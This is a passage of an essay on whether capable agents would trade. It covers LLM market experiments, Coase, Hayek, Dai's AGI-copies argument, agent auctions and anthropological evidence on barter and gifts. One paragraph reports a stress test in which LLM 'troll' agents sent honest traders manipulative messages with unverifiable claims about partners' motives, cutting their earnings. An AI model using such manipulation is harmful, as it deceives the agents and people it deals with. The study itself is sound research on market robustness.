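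| Contracting | Both sides can sign a contract with a fine of 6 for breach | 271 | 287 | 1,130 |
| Global reputation | Everyone sees a trust score for each trader | 283 | 256 | 1,105 |
| Judicial | Victims can pay 1 to file a complaint | 206 | 189 | 852 |
| Costly sanctions | A trader can pay 1 to make another lose 3 | 189 | 160 | 685 |

The baseline market, where traders had only messages, never collapsed, even though Ng and Shen begin from the premise that self-interested agents drift into mutual cheating unless something restrains them. It made 12,563 trades and beat four of the seven formal mechanisms. The theory of repeated games can explain this, because the baseline already had most of the conditions that sustain cooperation in repeated dealing. The traders kept the same neighbours throughout, saw a complete and accurate record of each past partner's behaviour, and were not told when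 the game would end.

Mediation did best, and it was the only condition in which earnings rose each time more trolls arrived. The traders used the mediator for 57.8 percent of their trades and, according to Ng and Shen, never cheated in the rest. Ng and Shen suggest that the mediator's availability deterred cheating, but they give no cheating rate for the market without a mediator, so honest traders may have behaved just as well there. The traders were also told that the mediator was their "strongest tool against defection" and were advised to use it with any partner that had a history of cheating. The mediator was free, never made a mistake and could not take a bribe.

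Contracts did much worse here than in CoopEval, where a similar mechanism scored 80 and mediation scored 70. In CoopEval the agreed payments took effect automatically, while here the traders had to propose, review and sign each contract and then deliver. They broke 708 of the 3,330 contracts that came due (21.3 percent) and completed only 2,717 trades in all. The fine was more than a trader could gain by withholding a single unit, so some of these breaches may have happened because traders didn't have the goods ready, not because they chose to cheat.

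Ng and Shen think sanctions did poorly because traders left others to pay for punishment, and that the judicial system did poorly because the filing fee and the fines for false complaints discouraged victims from using it. Neither reason can fully explain the results, because if traders had simply not used these mechanisms, both markets should have done about as well as the one with messages alone. They earned only 189 and 206 in the first fifty rounds, before any troll had arrived, while the market with messages alone earned 318. The punishments may have destroyed value, or talk of them may have made traders more suspicious.

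Ng and Shen then tried to break the mediated market with trolls that were themselves language models, testing six versions of the trolls' instructions. Under the last version, the trolls sent honest traders messages that cited a real trade and added a claim nobody could check, such as that a partner was saving its best prices for someone else. These messages and a flood of bait offers cut honest traders' earnings by 13.3 percent, to 1,350. In the first fifty rounds after the trolls arrived, trades between honest traders fell from 1,912 to 1,367. Accurate records protected traders against false claims about what a partner had done, but not against claims about its motives.

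Each condition ran only once, with a single model, so the ranking is tentative. The first version of the clever trolls raised honest agents' earnings by 14 percent. Ng and Shen think these trolls accidentally made the market more liquid, but the increase could just as well be chance. If two runs can differ that much by chance, mediation's 15 percent lead over network rewiring and the 13.3 percent drop could be chance too.

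### Who would build the enforcement

Capable agents could probably create the simpler kinds of enforcement themselves. An agent that remembers its partners and expects to meet them again can refuse to deal with those that cheated, provided it can recognise them. Respect for possession can develop through similar mutual adjustment. In Ng and Shen's market, the software gave every trader a permanent name and an accurate record, and no trader could take goods that another had not offered. Agents on an open network might have none of these safeguards unless someone built them.

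Large, one-off or anonymous deals also need an enforcer, such as an escrow service or a court. Agents that can see what they lose without one would want one, and Ng and Shen's traders did vote on how their mediator should work. But they chose from a short list of rules that the experimenters had written, and the experimenters' software carried out the rules. Traders would also have to cooperate to pay for an enforcer, and each would prefer that the others pay.

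One agent could solve that problem by enforcing bargains for profit. Myerson and Satterthwaite show how much of the gains from trade could be lost if buyer and seller can deal only through a broker who sets the terms to maximize his own profit. If their values are spread evenly from 0 to 1, he allows a sale only when the buyer's value exceeds the seller's by at least 1/2, which loses half of those gains. An enforcer strong enough to make both sides deliver may also be strong enough to take the goods.

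The enforcer's rules also affect which kinds of cunning succeed. *Fundamental Market Design as a Layer of AI-Agent Alignment* (Inverso, Tuosto and Žunić, 2026) compares two kinds of exchange. One processes orders one at a time, so traders profit by being a few milliseconds faster than others. The other collects orders and matches them in batches, so speed matters much less. The same traders could behave quite differently under the two systems, and more capable traders would be better at exploiting whichever rules they faced.

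Capability therefore helps agents enforce bargains most when they deal often, in modest amounts, and under identities they cannot easily abandon. In other conditions, agents would probably depend, at least at first, on enforcement that someone else had already set up.

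## When agents are directed rather than paid

A warehouse manager who wants some boxes moved tells one of her staff to move them, rather than asking for quotes. Employees spend much of the day following instructions like this, even in countries where almost everything is for sale. Command can therefore replace exchange without violence.

### Why firms exist

The economist Ronald Coase wanted to know why so much work in market economies is done under orders. In *The Nature of the Firm*, Coase (1937) observed that a workman who changes departments goes "because he is ordered to do so", whereas the theory of the day held that workers move to wherever their labour earns the most.

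His explanation is that using prices has transaction costs, such as finding out what the prices are and negotiating a separate contract for each purchase. A single long-term contract would save some of this effort, but the buyer can rarely say far in advance exactly what he will want. Employment solves this problem because the worker agrees, in return for a wage, to obey the employer within certain limits, and the employer settles the details later. A firm thus starts with one exchange that replaces many others.

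Coase then had to explain why one big firm doesn't produce everything. He thought that as a firm grows, each extra transaction probably costs more to organise, and that the person in charge makes more mistakes about where resources would do most good. A firm therefore expands until organising one more transaction inside it would cost as much as carrying it out on the market or in another firm.

Suppose a workshop needs 50 small jobs done each day. Buying a job from outside costs 2 in searching and haggling. Managing jobs in-house costs 0.05 for the first, 0.10 for the second, and 0.05 more for each job after that. The workshop manages 40 jobs itself and buys the other 10. If software halves the cost of buying, the workshop manages only 20. But if the same software also cuts the cost of managing by four-fifths, the fiftieth job costs 0.50 to manage and 1 to buy, so the workshop buys nothing.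 Coase makes this point about the telephone, which would shrink firms if it reduced the cost of using prices more than it reduced the cost of organising.

AI agents could lower both costs. Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Coasean Singularity?* that agents may come to learn prices, negotiate, write contracts and check compliance very cheaply. They expect large shifts in what firms make and what they buy. They also describe ways agents could make markets work worse, for instance by flooding employers with job applications or prompting sellers to make prices harder to compare. An agent that can check a supplier's work cheaply can probably do the same for an employee's, so better agents don't necessarily mean more exchange.

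The agents in their chapter mostly don't trade for themselves. An agent might negotiate the rent on a holiday home, but its principal, the person it acts for, pays the money and gets the holiday. Shahidi and colleagues note that AI agents, unlike human ones, get no utility from pay. These agents obey because somebody built them to, not in exchange for pay as Coase's workman does.

### What a manager cannot know

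Hayek (1945), in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, argues that central planners lack the knowledge to direct an economy well, because nobody knows every resource and preference. If one mind did, he grants, finding the best use of the resources would be a matter of logic. A shipper who fills half-empty tramp steamers, for example, makes a living from facts that few others know and that soon go out of date. A central office that collects statistics loses such facts, because it has to lump together goods that differ in location and quality. Hayek therefore wants to leave decisions to the "man on the spot".

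That person still needs to know how scarce things are elsewhere. If a source of tin disappears, or somebody finds a new use for tin, its price rises. People who have never heard of the cause then use less tin or switch to substitutes, whose prices rise as well. Each of them has to watch only a few prices.

Hayek also says that even a single mind with all the data would constantly have to use "rates of equivalence", numbers that express how much each resource matters to the whole plan. They save the planner from working everything out again after each small change. Economists call such a number a shadow price. It carries information as a market price does, though nobody buys or sells anything, so Hayek's argument does not prove that intelligent agents must trade. An organisation could announce shadow prices to its members and let each decide on the spot, provided that the members were honest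 about what they needed.

### Copies with one goal

The computer engineer Wei Dai (2019) argued in *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale* that AI could remove much of what stops firms from growing. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that could do roughly any intellectual job a person can. Large firms already have some advantages, such as spreading fixed costs over more output. Dai thinks they stop growing because the cost of coordinating people rises faster than their number. Dai attributes this largely to people wanting different things, so that managers have to monitor staff and staff hide things from managers. If every worker were an AGI loyal to the chief executive, nearly all of these costs would disappear. Judging by output alone, Dai sees no reason why copies of one AGI shouldn't control the whole economy.

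Such copies would avoid the bargaining problem that Myerson and Satterthwaite found, in which a buyer and seller miss worthwhile deals because neither will reveal what the object is really worth to them. Two copies with a common goal could tell each other its value, and the object would go to whichever could use it better.

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, objected in the comments that copies would still know different things. In his experience of large companies, the trouble was that the company's plan was too big and complex to understand, not that he wanted something different from the company. Dai replied that this seemed a much smaller problem than conflicting goals. He suggested that the AGI could use what the economist Robin Hanson calls the "divisions" model, where each division works like a separate company and the chief executive steps in only in the rare cases where coordination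 adds value. In Dai's version, this includes making the divisions charge one another efficient prices.

Copies doing different work would have different information. For example, one might be reading hospital records while another talked to a supplier. *AGIs as collectives* argues that copies that generate new knowledge would work more efficiently if people put them in contact to share it. Software can share what it learns much faster than office staff can, but a copy that read everything the others had learned would have little time for anything else.

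Computing time would also remain scarce. Suppose three copies share four hours on a powerful computer, and each hour contributes the following amount to their common goal.

| Copy's task | First hour | Second hour | Third hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug search | 10 | 8 | 6 |
| Chip design | 9 | 5 | 1 |
| Translation | 7 | 3 | 1 |

The best plan gives two hours to the drug search and one to each of the other tasks. The organisation can produce this allocation by announcing a price of 6.5 and telling each copy to take every hour worth more than that. If progress on the drug search makes its third hour worth 7.5, the copies will ask for five hours in all. The organisation then raises the price to just over 7, and the translation copy gives up its hour, even if it has no information about the drug search.

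Human managers who cared mainly about their own departments would spoil this scheme by exaggerating. The translation manager, for example, could claim that his hour was worth 20. A company can discourage such claims by making departments pay for hours out of a fixed budget. Copies with a common goal have no reason to exaggerate, because the extra hour would come from more valuable work. They need to know the price, but they don't need to pay it. With only three copies, they hardly need even the price, since one of them could collect all nine numbers and pick the four largest. Prices become useful when thousands of copies have needs that change faster than anyone can read their reports.

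The copies must share a goal, which running on the same model doesn't guarantee. If one copy buys a house for its principal and another sells it for somebody else, their goals for the price conflict. Dai assumes that all the copies serve one person or a closely coordinated group. He accepts that his argument doesn't apply to an economy of separate AI services, each optimised for a particular task, because their aims would conflict. He also expects only that an AGI's copies could "probably" specialise without drifting away from the goal of the whole.

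Agents in the scheme might coordinate badly even if they were perfectly loyal. Dai acknowledges that Hanson thinks agents with perfectly matched values can still coordinate poorly, and that he couldn't find out from Hanson which other factors matter. Shah came to agree during the exchange that conflicts of interest are the larger problem in companies. Neither Dai nor Shah had data on AGI.

### Orders and auctions in today's systems

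AI agents today mostly do work that people assign to them. Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, studied about 400,000 interactive sessions with its coding agent, Claude Code, to see whether people without coding experience can direct it through complex technical work. The sessions took place between October 2025 and April 2026 and involved some 235,000 people. Users spend an average of 20 hours a week with the tool. In an earlier study of its own staff, Anthropic reported that some worked less with colleagues as they worked more with Claude, so directing an agent seems to have replaced some cooperation between people.

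When several agents work together, one often directs the others. In *Economy of Minds*, Qi, Su and colleagues (2026) describe this as the natural approach, with a central orchestrator that creates the other agents, gives each a speciality and coordinates their work. They also see a weakness in it, because every decision has to pass through one point. None of this shows what agents would choose for themselves, since companies build them to take instructions.

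Some computer scientists have tried prices instead. According to a survey that CommerceNet cites, the idea goes back to Ivan Sutherland, who auctioned time on a shared computer in 1968. In *Markets and Computation* (1988), Mark Miller and Eric Drexler developed it into "agoric" computing, named after the Greek word for a marketplace. They argued that prices can combine local decisions by many parties into sensible behaviour across the whole system. In a companion paper, *Incentive Engineering for Computational Resource Management* (1988), they proposed to auction processor time and let programs negotiate for storage. The storage market would also remove groups of useless data that refer only to one another, even where the data crosses between parties that don't trust each other. This would be hard for a single scheduler, because each party could insist that its data was important.

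*Economy of Minds* applies a similar idea to language models. All of its agents run on the same fixed model and differ only in their written instructions, which tell each agent when to offer to act and what to do. At each step of a task, the agents that offer to act bid in an auction, and the highest bidder acts. It pays its bid to the agent that acted just before it and keeps any reward its action earns.

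Suppose a planner bids 2, an executor then bids 5, a verifier bids 6, and the verifier's answer earns a reward of 10. The planner pays its bid to the system, and each later agent pays its bid to the agent before it, so the planner gains 3, the executor 1 and the verifier 4. If the answer is wrong, the verifier loses 6 while the other two still profit. But a verifier that keeps losing will go bankrupt, and then nobody pays the executor, so the losses gradually reach the earlier agents.

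Between tasks, every agent also pays rent. The system deletes agents whose wealth falls below zero, replaces them with rewritten versions, and adds variants of the richest agents. It sets each new agent's bid just above its rivals', so the new agent wins its first auction and gets a trial.

Qi and colleagues report that their market turns weak agents into a strong group, but their results are mixed. They tested it on MATH, a collection of mathematics problems, with agents based on the small model Llama-3.1-8B that could write only short outputs. In the best run, the group's accuracy rose from 15.9 to 57.0 percent, compared with 51.9 percent for the same model working alone without restrictions, but the average across runs was only 43.9 percent. The market did better on questions about company filings, where Qi and colleagues also removed parts of the system to see what each contributed.

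| Version | Average accuracy | Best run |
|---|---|---|
| One agent with all the tools | 45.0% | 45.0% |
| Full market | 52.5% | 65.0% |
| No auctions | 48.0% | 58.5% |
| No variants of rich agents | 33.5% | 60.0% |
| No rewriting of failed agents | 26.0% | 40.0% |

Removing the auctions lowered performance by 4.5 points on average, while no longer rewriting failed agents lowered it by 26.5. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from discarding bad instructions and building on good ones.

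It's also doubtful that these agents exchange anything. They don't choose their bids, they can't refuse a payment, and they have no use for their wealth. When Qi and colleagues test a trained population, they switch the payments off, and the fixed bids alone determine which agent acts. During training, the money determines which instructions survive, so it works more like natural selection than trade.

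*Decentralized LLM Workflows via Sequential Auctions* (2026) compares price and command more directly. On a set of mathematics problems, auctions among agents produced more accurate answers than a router, a model instructed to assign the work, at about the same cost. In a simulated market for news research, a group of small models achieved 82 percent of the accuracy gain that a more powerful model has over a single small one, for about a tenth of the powerful model's cost. The agents' own work cost 0.054 cents per task, but the market's assessor raised the total to 0.102 cents, so nearly half the spending went on something like Coase's cost of using prices.

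These experiments suggest that prices can be a good way to manage a group of agents. But the researchers controlled all the agents and wrote the rules of both markets, much as a department store might let its sections bid for floor space. An owner's decision to use internal prices doesn't show that agents would trade without an owner.

### Whether agents would need money

Krishnan and Imas, in *Will money still exist in the agentic economy?*, tested whether language models could get by without money. Each agent started with its own good, tried to get a different one, and could take one action per round. Barter, which requires a partner who has what you want and wants what you have, worked in small groups, but its success rate fell below 50 percent with 8 to 12 agents. A central planner helped only slightly. Letting the agents issue IOUs also helped little, because the IOUs never began to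 circulate as money, though in conversation the models identified this as the smart thing to do. When the agents could post bids and offers on an exchange that used money, all of them got the goods they were trying to get.

Krishnan and Imas conclude that an economy of AI agents won't organise itself and needs designed institutions. Their small experiment partly supports this, at least for agents that hold goods separately. But the experiment introduced money and an organised marketplace together, so it's unclear how much each helped. Money made it easier to find a trade, but prices stayed fixed throughout the run with eight agents, so agents couldn't learn from prices that a good had become scarcer.

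The planner's poor performance is surprising, because the problem is easy for anyone with authority over the goods. Suppose Ravi has an apple and wants bread, Mei has bread and wants cheese, and Tom has cheese and wants an apple. No two of them can make a swap that satisfies both. A planner who knows all this can order three deliveries, and nobody needs money. Twelve agents would need at most twelve deliveries. The result probably reflects how this particular planner worked and is weak evidence against planning in general. Agents need money when each controls its own goods and will part with them only for something in return.

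### Can software discover prices?

Followers of Mises and Hayek, known as the Austrian school, doubt that any AI, however capable, could plan an economy. Human Progress and Marginal Revolution's *AIs and Spontaneous Order* (2025) both present the argument that prices come from competing bids by entrepreneurs testing guesses about what people will want, rather than existing beforehand as facts a computer could collect. Mises argued in 1920 that without real exchange, planners have no meaningful prices for capital goods such as machines.

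This objection applies to Dai's single organisation, which would own all the machines. If it still sold things to people, it could learn from their purchases what consumer goods were worth, and work out the value of a machine from what the machine helped to produce. Coase notes in passing that retailing costs would disappear only if somebody abolished consumers' choice. Losing the variety of guesses about demand would be more serious. Shah worried that divisions of one firm would no longer compete with outside rivals, although he guessed that the effect was small. It could be larger for copies of one AGI, because they might all misjudge demand in the same way, with no other firm to prove them wrong.

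Mises Wire's *When AI Agents Trade with AI Agents, Price Discovery Dies* extends the objection to agents that do trade. If the buyer's and seller's agents both have preset goals, the price they settle on was already implicit in those goals, so they discover nothing by trading. On this view, an economy of such agents is closer to central planning than to a market.

Agents can discover a price by trading even when their goals were assigned to them. The price can follow from their goals without any one agent being able to work it out alone, just as two people's secret numbers have a definite sum that nobody knows until the numbers are added. *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (2026) replicates, with language models, the double-auction experiments that the economist Vernon Smith published in 1962, in which human traders converged on the competitive price. Smith had assigned his traders' values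 in advance, but no trader knew the competitive price until trading revealed it. If that counts as discovery for human traders, it should count for software too.

The Austrians have a better case where people don't yet know what they want. A woman who looks round a house may realise that she cares about daylight, which she never mentioned to her agent. According to Knowledge Problem, a site with a Hayekian view of markets, the hard part of using agents is likely to be stating and learning preferences, not carrying out transactions. Shahidi and colleagues are more hopeful. They imagine an agent that notices a buyer keeps choosing houses with large windows and nearby parks, and asks about it.

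Mises Wire also claims that software can't have an entrepreneur's alertness to unrecognised opportunities. As evidence, it reports that fraud takes 20 to 30 percent of digital advertising spending because automated buyers pay for clicks from bots. This is a good reason to worry about buyers that measure the wrong thing, but it doesn't show that an AI system couldn't think of a new product and find out whether people would pay for it.

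### When agents could do without exchange

Capable agents wouldn't need economic exchange if they shared a goal, could trust one another to keep to it, and could pass on enough information to put each resource to its best use. They might still use prices to ration computing time, but no agent would have to pay another for its help. Under these conditions, two copies of an AI system could help each other for free and would gain nothing by charging for it.

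Agents with different goals can also work under one authority, but somebody has to make them obey. An employer pays them a wage, so human firms depend on exchange even though managers direct the daily work. A slave owner uses force. The makers of AI agents design them to obey, and an agent that obeys for that reason needs neither a wage nor a threat.

The natural-law view therefore has to be limited to capable agents that have separate goals and are free to refuse. An organisation of loyal copies would fit that description when it dealt with outsiders, such as customers or rival organisations, even if its members never traded with one another.

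## What human societies show about trade and markets

People have separate goals and can often refuse a bad offer, and every human population has the intelligence to trade. Differences in how societies trade must therefore come from something other than capability. If capability were enough to produce either exchange or markets, we should find that one in every society. This test is imperfect because many of the societies anthropologists have described had already met outside traders and may have learned from them.

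### Four ways to provide for a society

Polanyi classified economies by how goods reach the people who use them. He distinguished reciprocity between kin or partners, redistribution through a centre, market exchange, and householding, in which a group such as a peasant family or a medieval manor produces for its own use. MapAspects' *Polanyi and the economics of exchange* draws on the anthropologist Paul Bohannan, who stresses that a reciprocal transfer is part of how two people conduct their relationship, not what creates it.

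Most societies combine several ways of distributing goods. In the Trobriand Islands, off New Guinea, a man gave much of his best yam harvest to his sister's household, while his wife's brother did the same for his. Households therefore ate food from other people's gardens without anyone selling it. Polanyi thinks that the division of labour is as old as society and comes from differences in sex, geography and individual ability. On his account, people shared out the products of specialised work long before they used markets to do so.

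Polanyi also argued that governments made the modern market economy. Local markets and long-distance trade were old, but European towns kept them apart until states broke down the barriers in the fifteenth and sixteenth centuries. An economy run by prices also needs markets for labour, land and money, which Polanyi called fictitious commodities because nobody produces them to sell. He thought England had no competitive labour market until 1834, when Parliament set out to stop poor relief for able-bodied people outside the workhouse and so pushed them to look for paid work.

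Historians have since argued that prices mattered a good deal in ancient Rome and Babylonia. If so, Polanyi dated the change too late. But Rome had courts, coins and an army, so its example doesn't show that markets can exist without a state.

### Gifts that have to be returned

The anthropologist Bronisław Malinowski described a famous case of reciprocity, the kula, in *Argonauts of the Western Pacific* (1922). Men from a ring of islands off eastern New Guinea sailed long distances to give one another shell ornaments. Red necklaces travelled clockwise round the ring and white armshells counterclockwise. A man who received a necklace owed his partner an armshell of equal worth, which he could give a year later. The partner could not haggle over the return or take it by force, but a man who gave poor returns damaged his reputation. Nobody kept an ornament for long, and men won renown from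 the famous pieces they had held.

The kula is exchange, since each partner gives because the other does, but the ornaments had almost no practical use. The islanders got useful goods, such as clay pots, by bartering on the same voyages. They called this barter *gimwali*. Chapman's *Barter as a Universal Mode of Exchange* quotes Malinowski's remark that they made "a definite distinction between this and other forms of exchange". Custom let them haggle freely in *gimwali*, but only with people other than their kula partners. If a man was too grasping in the kula, they criticised him by saying that he conducted it like *gimwali*.

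Marcel Mauss used the kula in *The Gift*, an essay from the 1920s, to argue that gifts in many societies only look voluntary, because people are obliged to give, accept and repay them. On the north-west coast of North America, chiefs held feasts called potlatches at which they tried to give away more than their rivals could return, and a chief who could not match a gift lost standing. Fear of disgrace enforced repayment, much as reputation may have done among Greif's merchants. But the winner ended up with fewer blankets and a higher rank, so gains from trade in blankets can't explain why he gave them away.

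### The missing barter economy

Humphrey (1985) reported in *Barter and Economic Disintegration* that nobody had ever described a pure barter economy, or seen money emerge from one. Yet Adam Smith's explanation of money seems to imply that people once lived by barter. He saw money as a remedy for the inconvenience of barter. A baker who wants meat cannot get it from a butcher who already has all the bread he needs, so sensible people keep a stock of something nearly everyone will accept.

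The anthropologist David Graeber brought this finding to a wide audience in his book *Debt* (2011). In *On the invention of money*, he lists what anthropologists found where people did not use money in daily life. Some communities held gift-giving contests, some kept common stockpiles, and in some places neighbours tried to guess one another's dreams. Anthropologists found no community whose members dealt with one another mainly by barter, such as trading twenty chickens for a cow.

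Barter is common. Chapman quotes Richard Thurnwald, who wrote in 1932 that even small groups of hunters and gatherers, such as the Pygmies of Central Africa, bartered regularly. In 1979 and 1980, Humphrey studied the Lhomi of north-east Nepal, who depended on barter. Their land runs from rice terraces at about 3,000 feet to yak pasture at 16,000. Even small differences in height and sunlight give each village a different surplus, so the Lhomi have plenty to gain from trade.

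The Lhomi bartered even though they knew about money. Headmen in the region were collecting taxes in rupees in the early nineteenth century, when the valley lay on an important trade route between Tibet and India. By Humphrey's time the long-distance trade had shrunk and little cash reached the valley, so the Lhomi bartered money like any other good. They had no standard measures of weight or volume, so one deal did not set a price for the next. Humphrey thinks that barter becomes a system only where people do not exploit differences in exchange rates between communities. If she is right, these people pass up gains that a travelling merchant would have noticed.

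George Selgin, a monetary economist and Graeber's best-known critic, argues in FEE's *Is Barter a Myth?* (2016) that if barter works as badly as Smith said, any society that relied on it would soon have adopted money or perished, so we should not expect to find such a society. He also argues that Smith's theory is about trade between strangers. Neighbours can rely on favours because they keep meeting, but people who may never meet again have to swap or pay. Graeber accepted that barter ordinarily takes place between strangers or even enemies.

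Selgin's first argument explains why evidence of barter economies might be missing, but it isn't evidence that they existed. His second is stronger, although Humphrey found that barter tends to take place between people who know one another, because regular partners and meeting places save them from searching. Ganev (2025), in *Has the barter theory of the origins of money been rejected?*, takes a view close to Selgin's, arguing that the evidence refutes only a narrow version of the theory that assumes fully developed markets from the start.

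Graeber and Selgin also disagreed about whether trade between strangers could produce money. Graeber thought that such meetings were too rare to create a system, and that nobody would cross a desert without knowing what the people on the other side had and wanted. In the Cato Institute's *Graeber Once More*, Selgin answers that merchants made such journeys for centuries. Because the journey was risky, they had reason to carry goods that were easy to sell anywhere, and these goods could become money.

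Part of Selgin's defence counts against the natural-law view. He quotes the economist Carl Menger, who wrote in 1892 that people had probably lived "over immeasurable periods of time" in tribal and family economies without exchange, until private property helped to bring trade about. The passage shows that Menger never imagined a primitive world of pure barter. But if he was right, people as intelligent as we are went without exchange for ages, and their intelligence was not enough to produce trade without property.

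Menger may have been wrong about this, partly because favours between neighbours can be a form of exchange. Suppose a butcher gives a baker meat, and the baker later helps the butcher move house. The butcher is exchanging on credit if he would stop giving meat to a neighbour who never helped, and making a gift if he would carry on regardless. An observer can't easily tell whether it is exchange or a gift while both keep helping.

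### Stone that travelled

Archaeologists look for early exchange by tracing materials to their sources. Obsidian, a volcanic glass that makes sharp blades, is especially useful because its chemistry usually identifies the volcano it came from. Alison Brooks and colleagues reported in 2018 that people in the Olorgesailie basin in Kenya were using stone from at least 25 to 50 kilometres away about 300,000 years ago. People there also made red pigment from iron-rich rocks.

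The toolmakers might have obtained the stone by exchange, but 50 kilometres is only a couple of days' walk, so they could have fetched it themselves. In the nineteenth century, parties of Aboriginal men from the Lake Eyre region of South Australia walked hundreds of kilometres to collect red ochre, a pigment, from a mine in the Flinders Ranges.

Obsidian from Turkey reached early farming villages as far away as Jericho. In the 1960s, Colin Renfrew and his colleagues found that obsidian made up most of the chipped stone in villages within about 300 kilometres of a source, and that its share fell steeply at greater distances. Renfrew suggested that each village kept some of the obsidian it received and passed the rest on. If each village kept half, the tenth in the chain would receive 1/512 as much as the first.

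That fits the steep fall, but so do other explanations. Obsidian would also become scarcer with distance if families carried it when they moved, people gave it away at weddings, or raiders stole it. Even if villages passed it on peacefully, the blades don't show whether they got anything in return. Exchange seems likely over such distances, because few villagers would have made the whole journey, but the archaeological evidence for it is weaker than a map of the finds suggests.

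Written accounts describe exchange between peoples who shared no language. Herodotus, writing in the fifth century BCE, reports a Carthaginian story about trade on the African coast beyond Gibraltar. The Carthaginians laid their goods on the beach, went back to their ships and raised a smoke signal. The local people then came down, put gold beside the goods and withdrew. If the Carthaginians thought there was too little gold, they returned to their ships and waited for more. According to the story, neither side cheated.

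If the silent trade Herodotus described took place, two peoples with different customs bargained without speaking, as the natural-law view predicts. Both would still have needed to understand that a pile on the sand was an offer and that nobody could take it yet. But Herodotus heard the story second-hand, and the historian Paulo de Moraes Farias argued in 1974 that later accounts of silent trade in West Africa also draw a good deal on legend. Silent trade is therefore weaker evidence than its fame suggests.

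### The prisoner-of-war camp

Radford's account of the camp shows in much more detail how a market forms. Soon after their capture, the prisoners decided they didn't need to give food and cigarettes away, since everyone received about the same, and they began to trade. Rough exchange rates appeared within a week or two. By the end of a month, prisoners were quoting prices in cigarettes, which even non-smokers accepted because they could spend them later.

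The market became quite sophisticated. Prisoners advertised on notice boards, and one trader visited every board several times a day to profit from price differences. A man who spoke Urdu bought meat from the Sikh prisoners and sold them butter and jam, until others joined in and prices in the Indian wing moved closer to those elsewhere. Bread for immediate delivery cost more than bread promised for Monday. Prisoners kept their best cigarettes to smoke and paid with the worst ones.

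The camp's authorities later tried to control prices, with strong support from prisoners who believed that everything had a "just price". The camp shop could cross out advertisements whose prices differed from the recommended price by more than 5 percent. This worked at first. But in August 1944 supplies of food parcels and cigarettes fell by half, some goods became scarcer relative to others, and the official prices did not keep up. Trade moved to a black market, and the authorities eventually gave up trying to control prices.

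Radford stresses that the prisoners' economy arose spontaneously, from immediate needs and without conscious imitation. Mises Wire reports Graeber's reply that the prisoners already knew economies that used money, so it's no surprise that they created one. They even called their boards Exchange and Mart, after a British magazine of classified advertisements. Nobody can say what they would have done without that background, and the same is true of the students in Crockett, Smith and Wilson's virtual village. The failure of price control is better evidence for the natural-law view, because the prisoners kept trading at prices that their officers forbade and that many prisoners thought unfair.

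The market also had a limited role. The prisoners depended on the Germans and the Red Cross for necessities, and each received a roughly equal share whether or not he traded. In Polanyi's terms, the prisoners got their supplies through redistribution and used the market to adjust what they had received.

### Offers in fifteen societies

*“Economic man” in cross-cultural perspective* (Henrich, Boyd and colleagues, 2005) also compared how people bargain in fifteen small-scale societies, using the ultimatum game with 564 pairs of players. The first player receives a sum of money and offers part of it to the second. They divide the money that way if the second player accepts; otherwise, neither gets anything. Each pair played once and anonymously, usually for at least a day's wages.

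If both players cared only about money and knew this about each other, the second would accept any positive offer and the first would make the smallest one possible. Average offers from university students are usually 40 to 45 percent. In the fifteen societies, the average ranged from 25 percent among the Quichua of Ecuador to 57 percent in Lamalera, an Indonesian whaling village. The table shows eight of the societies. The two scores come from the field researchers' rankings of how much people depend on cooperation outside the family for their livelihoods, and how much they take part in markets.

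| Society | Livelihood | Cooperation | Market integration | Average offer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quichua | Gardening | 1 | 2 | 25% |
| Machiguenga | Gardening | 1 | 4.5 | 26% |
| Hadza | Foraging | 4 | 1.25 | 33% |
| Kazakhs | Herding | 2 | 9.25 | 36% |
| Gnau | Foraging and gardening | 3 | 5 | 38% |
| Shona | Farming | 1 | 10 | 44% |
| Aché | Gardening and foraging | 6 | 5 | 48% |
| Lamalera | Whaling and trade | 7 | 9 | 57% |

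People in societies with higher scores tended to make higher offers, and Henrich and colleagues found that the two scores together explain a substantial part of the variation. Age, sex, education and relative wealth did not consistently explain individual offers. So people who were more used to markets were, on the whole, more generous to an anonymous partner, the opposite of what we would expect if markets made people selfish.

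The market score alone accounts for only about a fifth of the variation across the fifteen averages, and about a seventh without Lamalera. The more market-oriented societies were also larger and more complex, so it is hard to separate the effect of buying and selling from the effect of living among many people. The study also doesn't show whether markets teach people to treat strangers fairly or spread more easily where people already do. In *Markets, Religion, Community Size, and the Evolution of Fairness and Punishment*, Henrich, Ensminger and colleagues (2010) argue that kinship and reciprocity do not readily explain fair dealing between strangers in large societies, and that such dealing may have needed particular norms and institutions.

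The refusals matter as much as the offers because each one cost both players money. The Hadza of Tanzania refused nine of the 21 offers worth a fifth of the total or less. The Quichua refused no offers. The Gnau of Papua New Guinea refused ten of 25 offers, and were nearly as likely to refuse more than half the money as less than half. Mauss's work on gifts helps explain why people would refuse large offers. In much of Melanesia, accepting a large gift puts the receiver in the giver's debt, and Henrich and colleagues found that play often resembled everyday life.

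Like players in the ultimatum game, traders always have to agree on how to divide a gain, and equally capable people in different societies disagree about which divisions are acceptable. The game itself isn't exchange, since the first player gives up money that nobody earned.

### Two meanings of "economic"

Findings like these revived a dispute that had divided economic anthropologists in the 1950s and 1960s. Polanyi had distinguished two meanings of the word "economic", as Kassner explains in *Economic process as institutionalization of values*. The formal meaning concerns choosing between uses of scarce means, and the substantive meaning concerns how people obtain their livelihood. Substantivists such as Polanyi and George Dalton held that the theory of choice and prices describes market economies but misdescribes others. Formalists such as Robbins Burling and Scott Cook replied that the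 theory applies to all economies because people everywhere have limited time and resources.

Bohannan's work, published in the 1950s, describes how the Tiv of Nigeria traditionally divided valuable things into three classes: food and household goods; cattle, slaves, white cloth and brass rods; and rights over people, especially wives. The Tiv readily exchanged things within a class, but a man who traded brass rods for food had to explain himself, while one who managed to trade food for brass rods was admired.

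A substantivist would say this shows that institutions decide what people can exchange for what. A formalist can reply that the Tiv were clearly trying to get the better of each deal, and that they needed such rules only because some people wanted to break them. Both points seem right. Radford's prisoners also banned trade in Red Cross toilet articles, which were scarce and meant for men in real need.

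Substantivists eventually accepted that people outside markets also make choices, and that price theory works well where prices govern the economy. Formalists also accepted that people may be pursuing rank or good relations with their kin, and that custom and law limit what they can sell. But if a man is maximising whether he sells his yams, gives them to his sister or lets them rot to impress his neighbours, the assumption that people maximise doesn't predict that he will trade. The argument faded in the 1970s without a clear winner.

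### Living by the market

In *Markets in Africa* (1962), Bohannan and Dalton distinguished societies that have marketplaces from societies that depend on them. In many African societies, people walked to a market to sell a few vegetables and meet friends, but they grew most of their own food and got land and labour through kinship. A fall in prices disappointed them but seldom threatened their survival.

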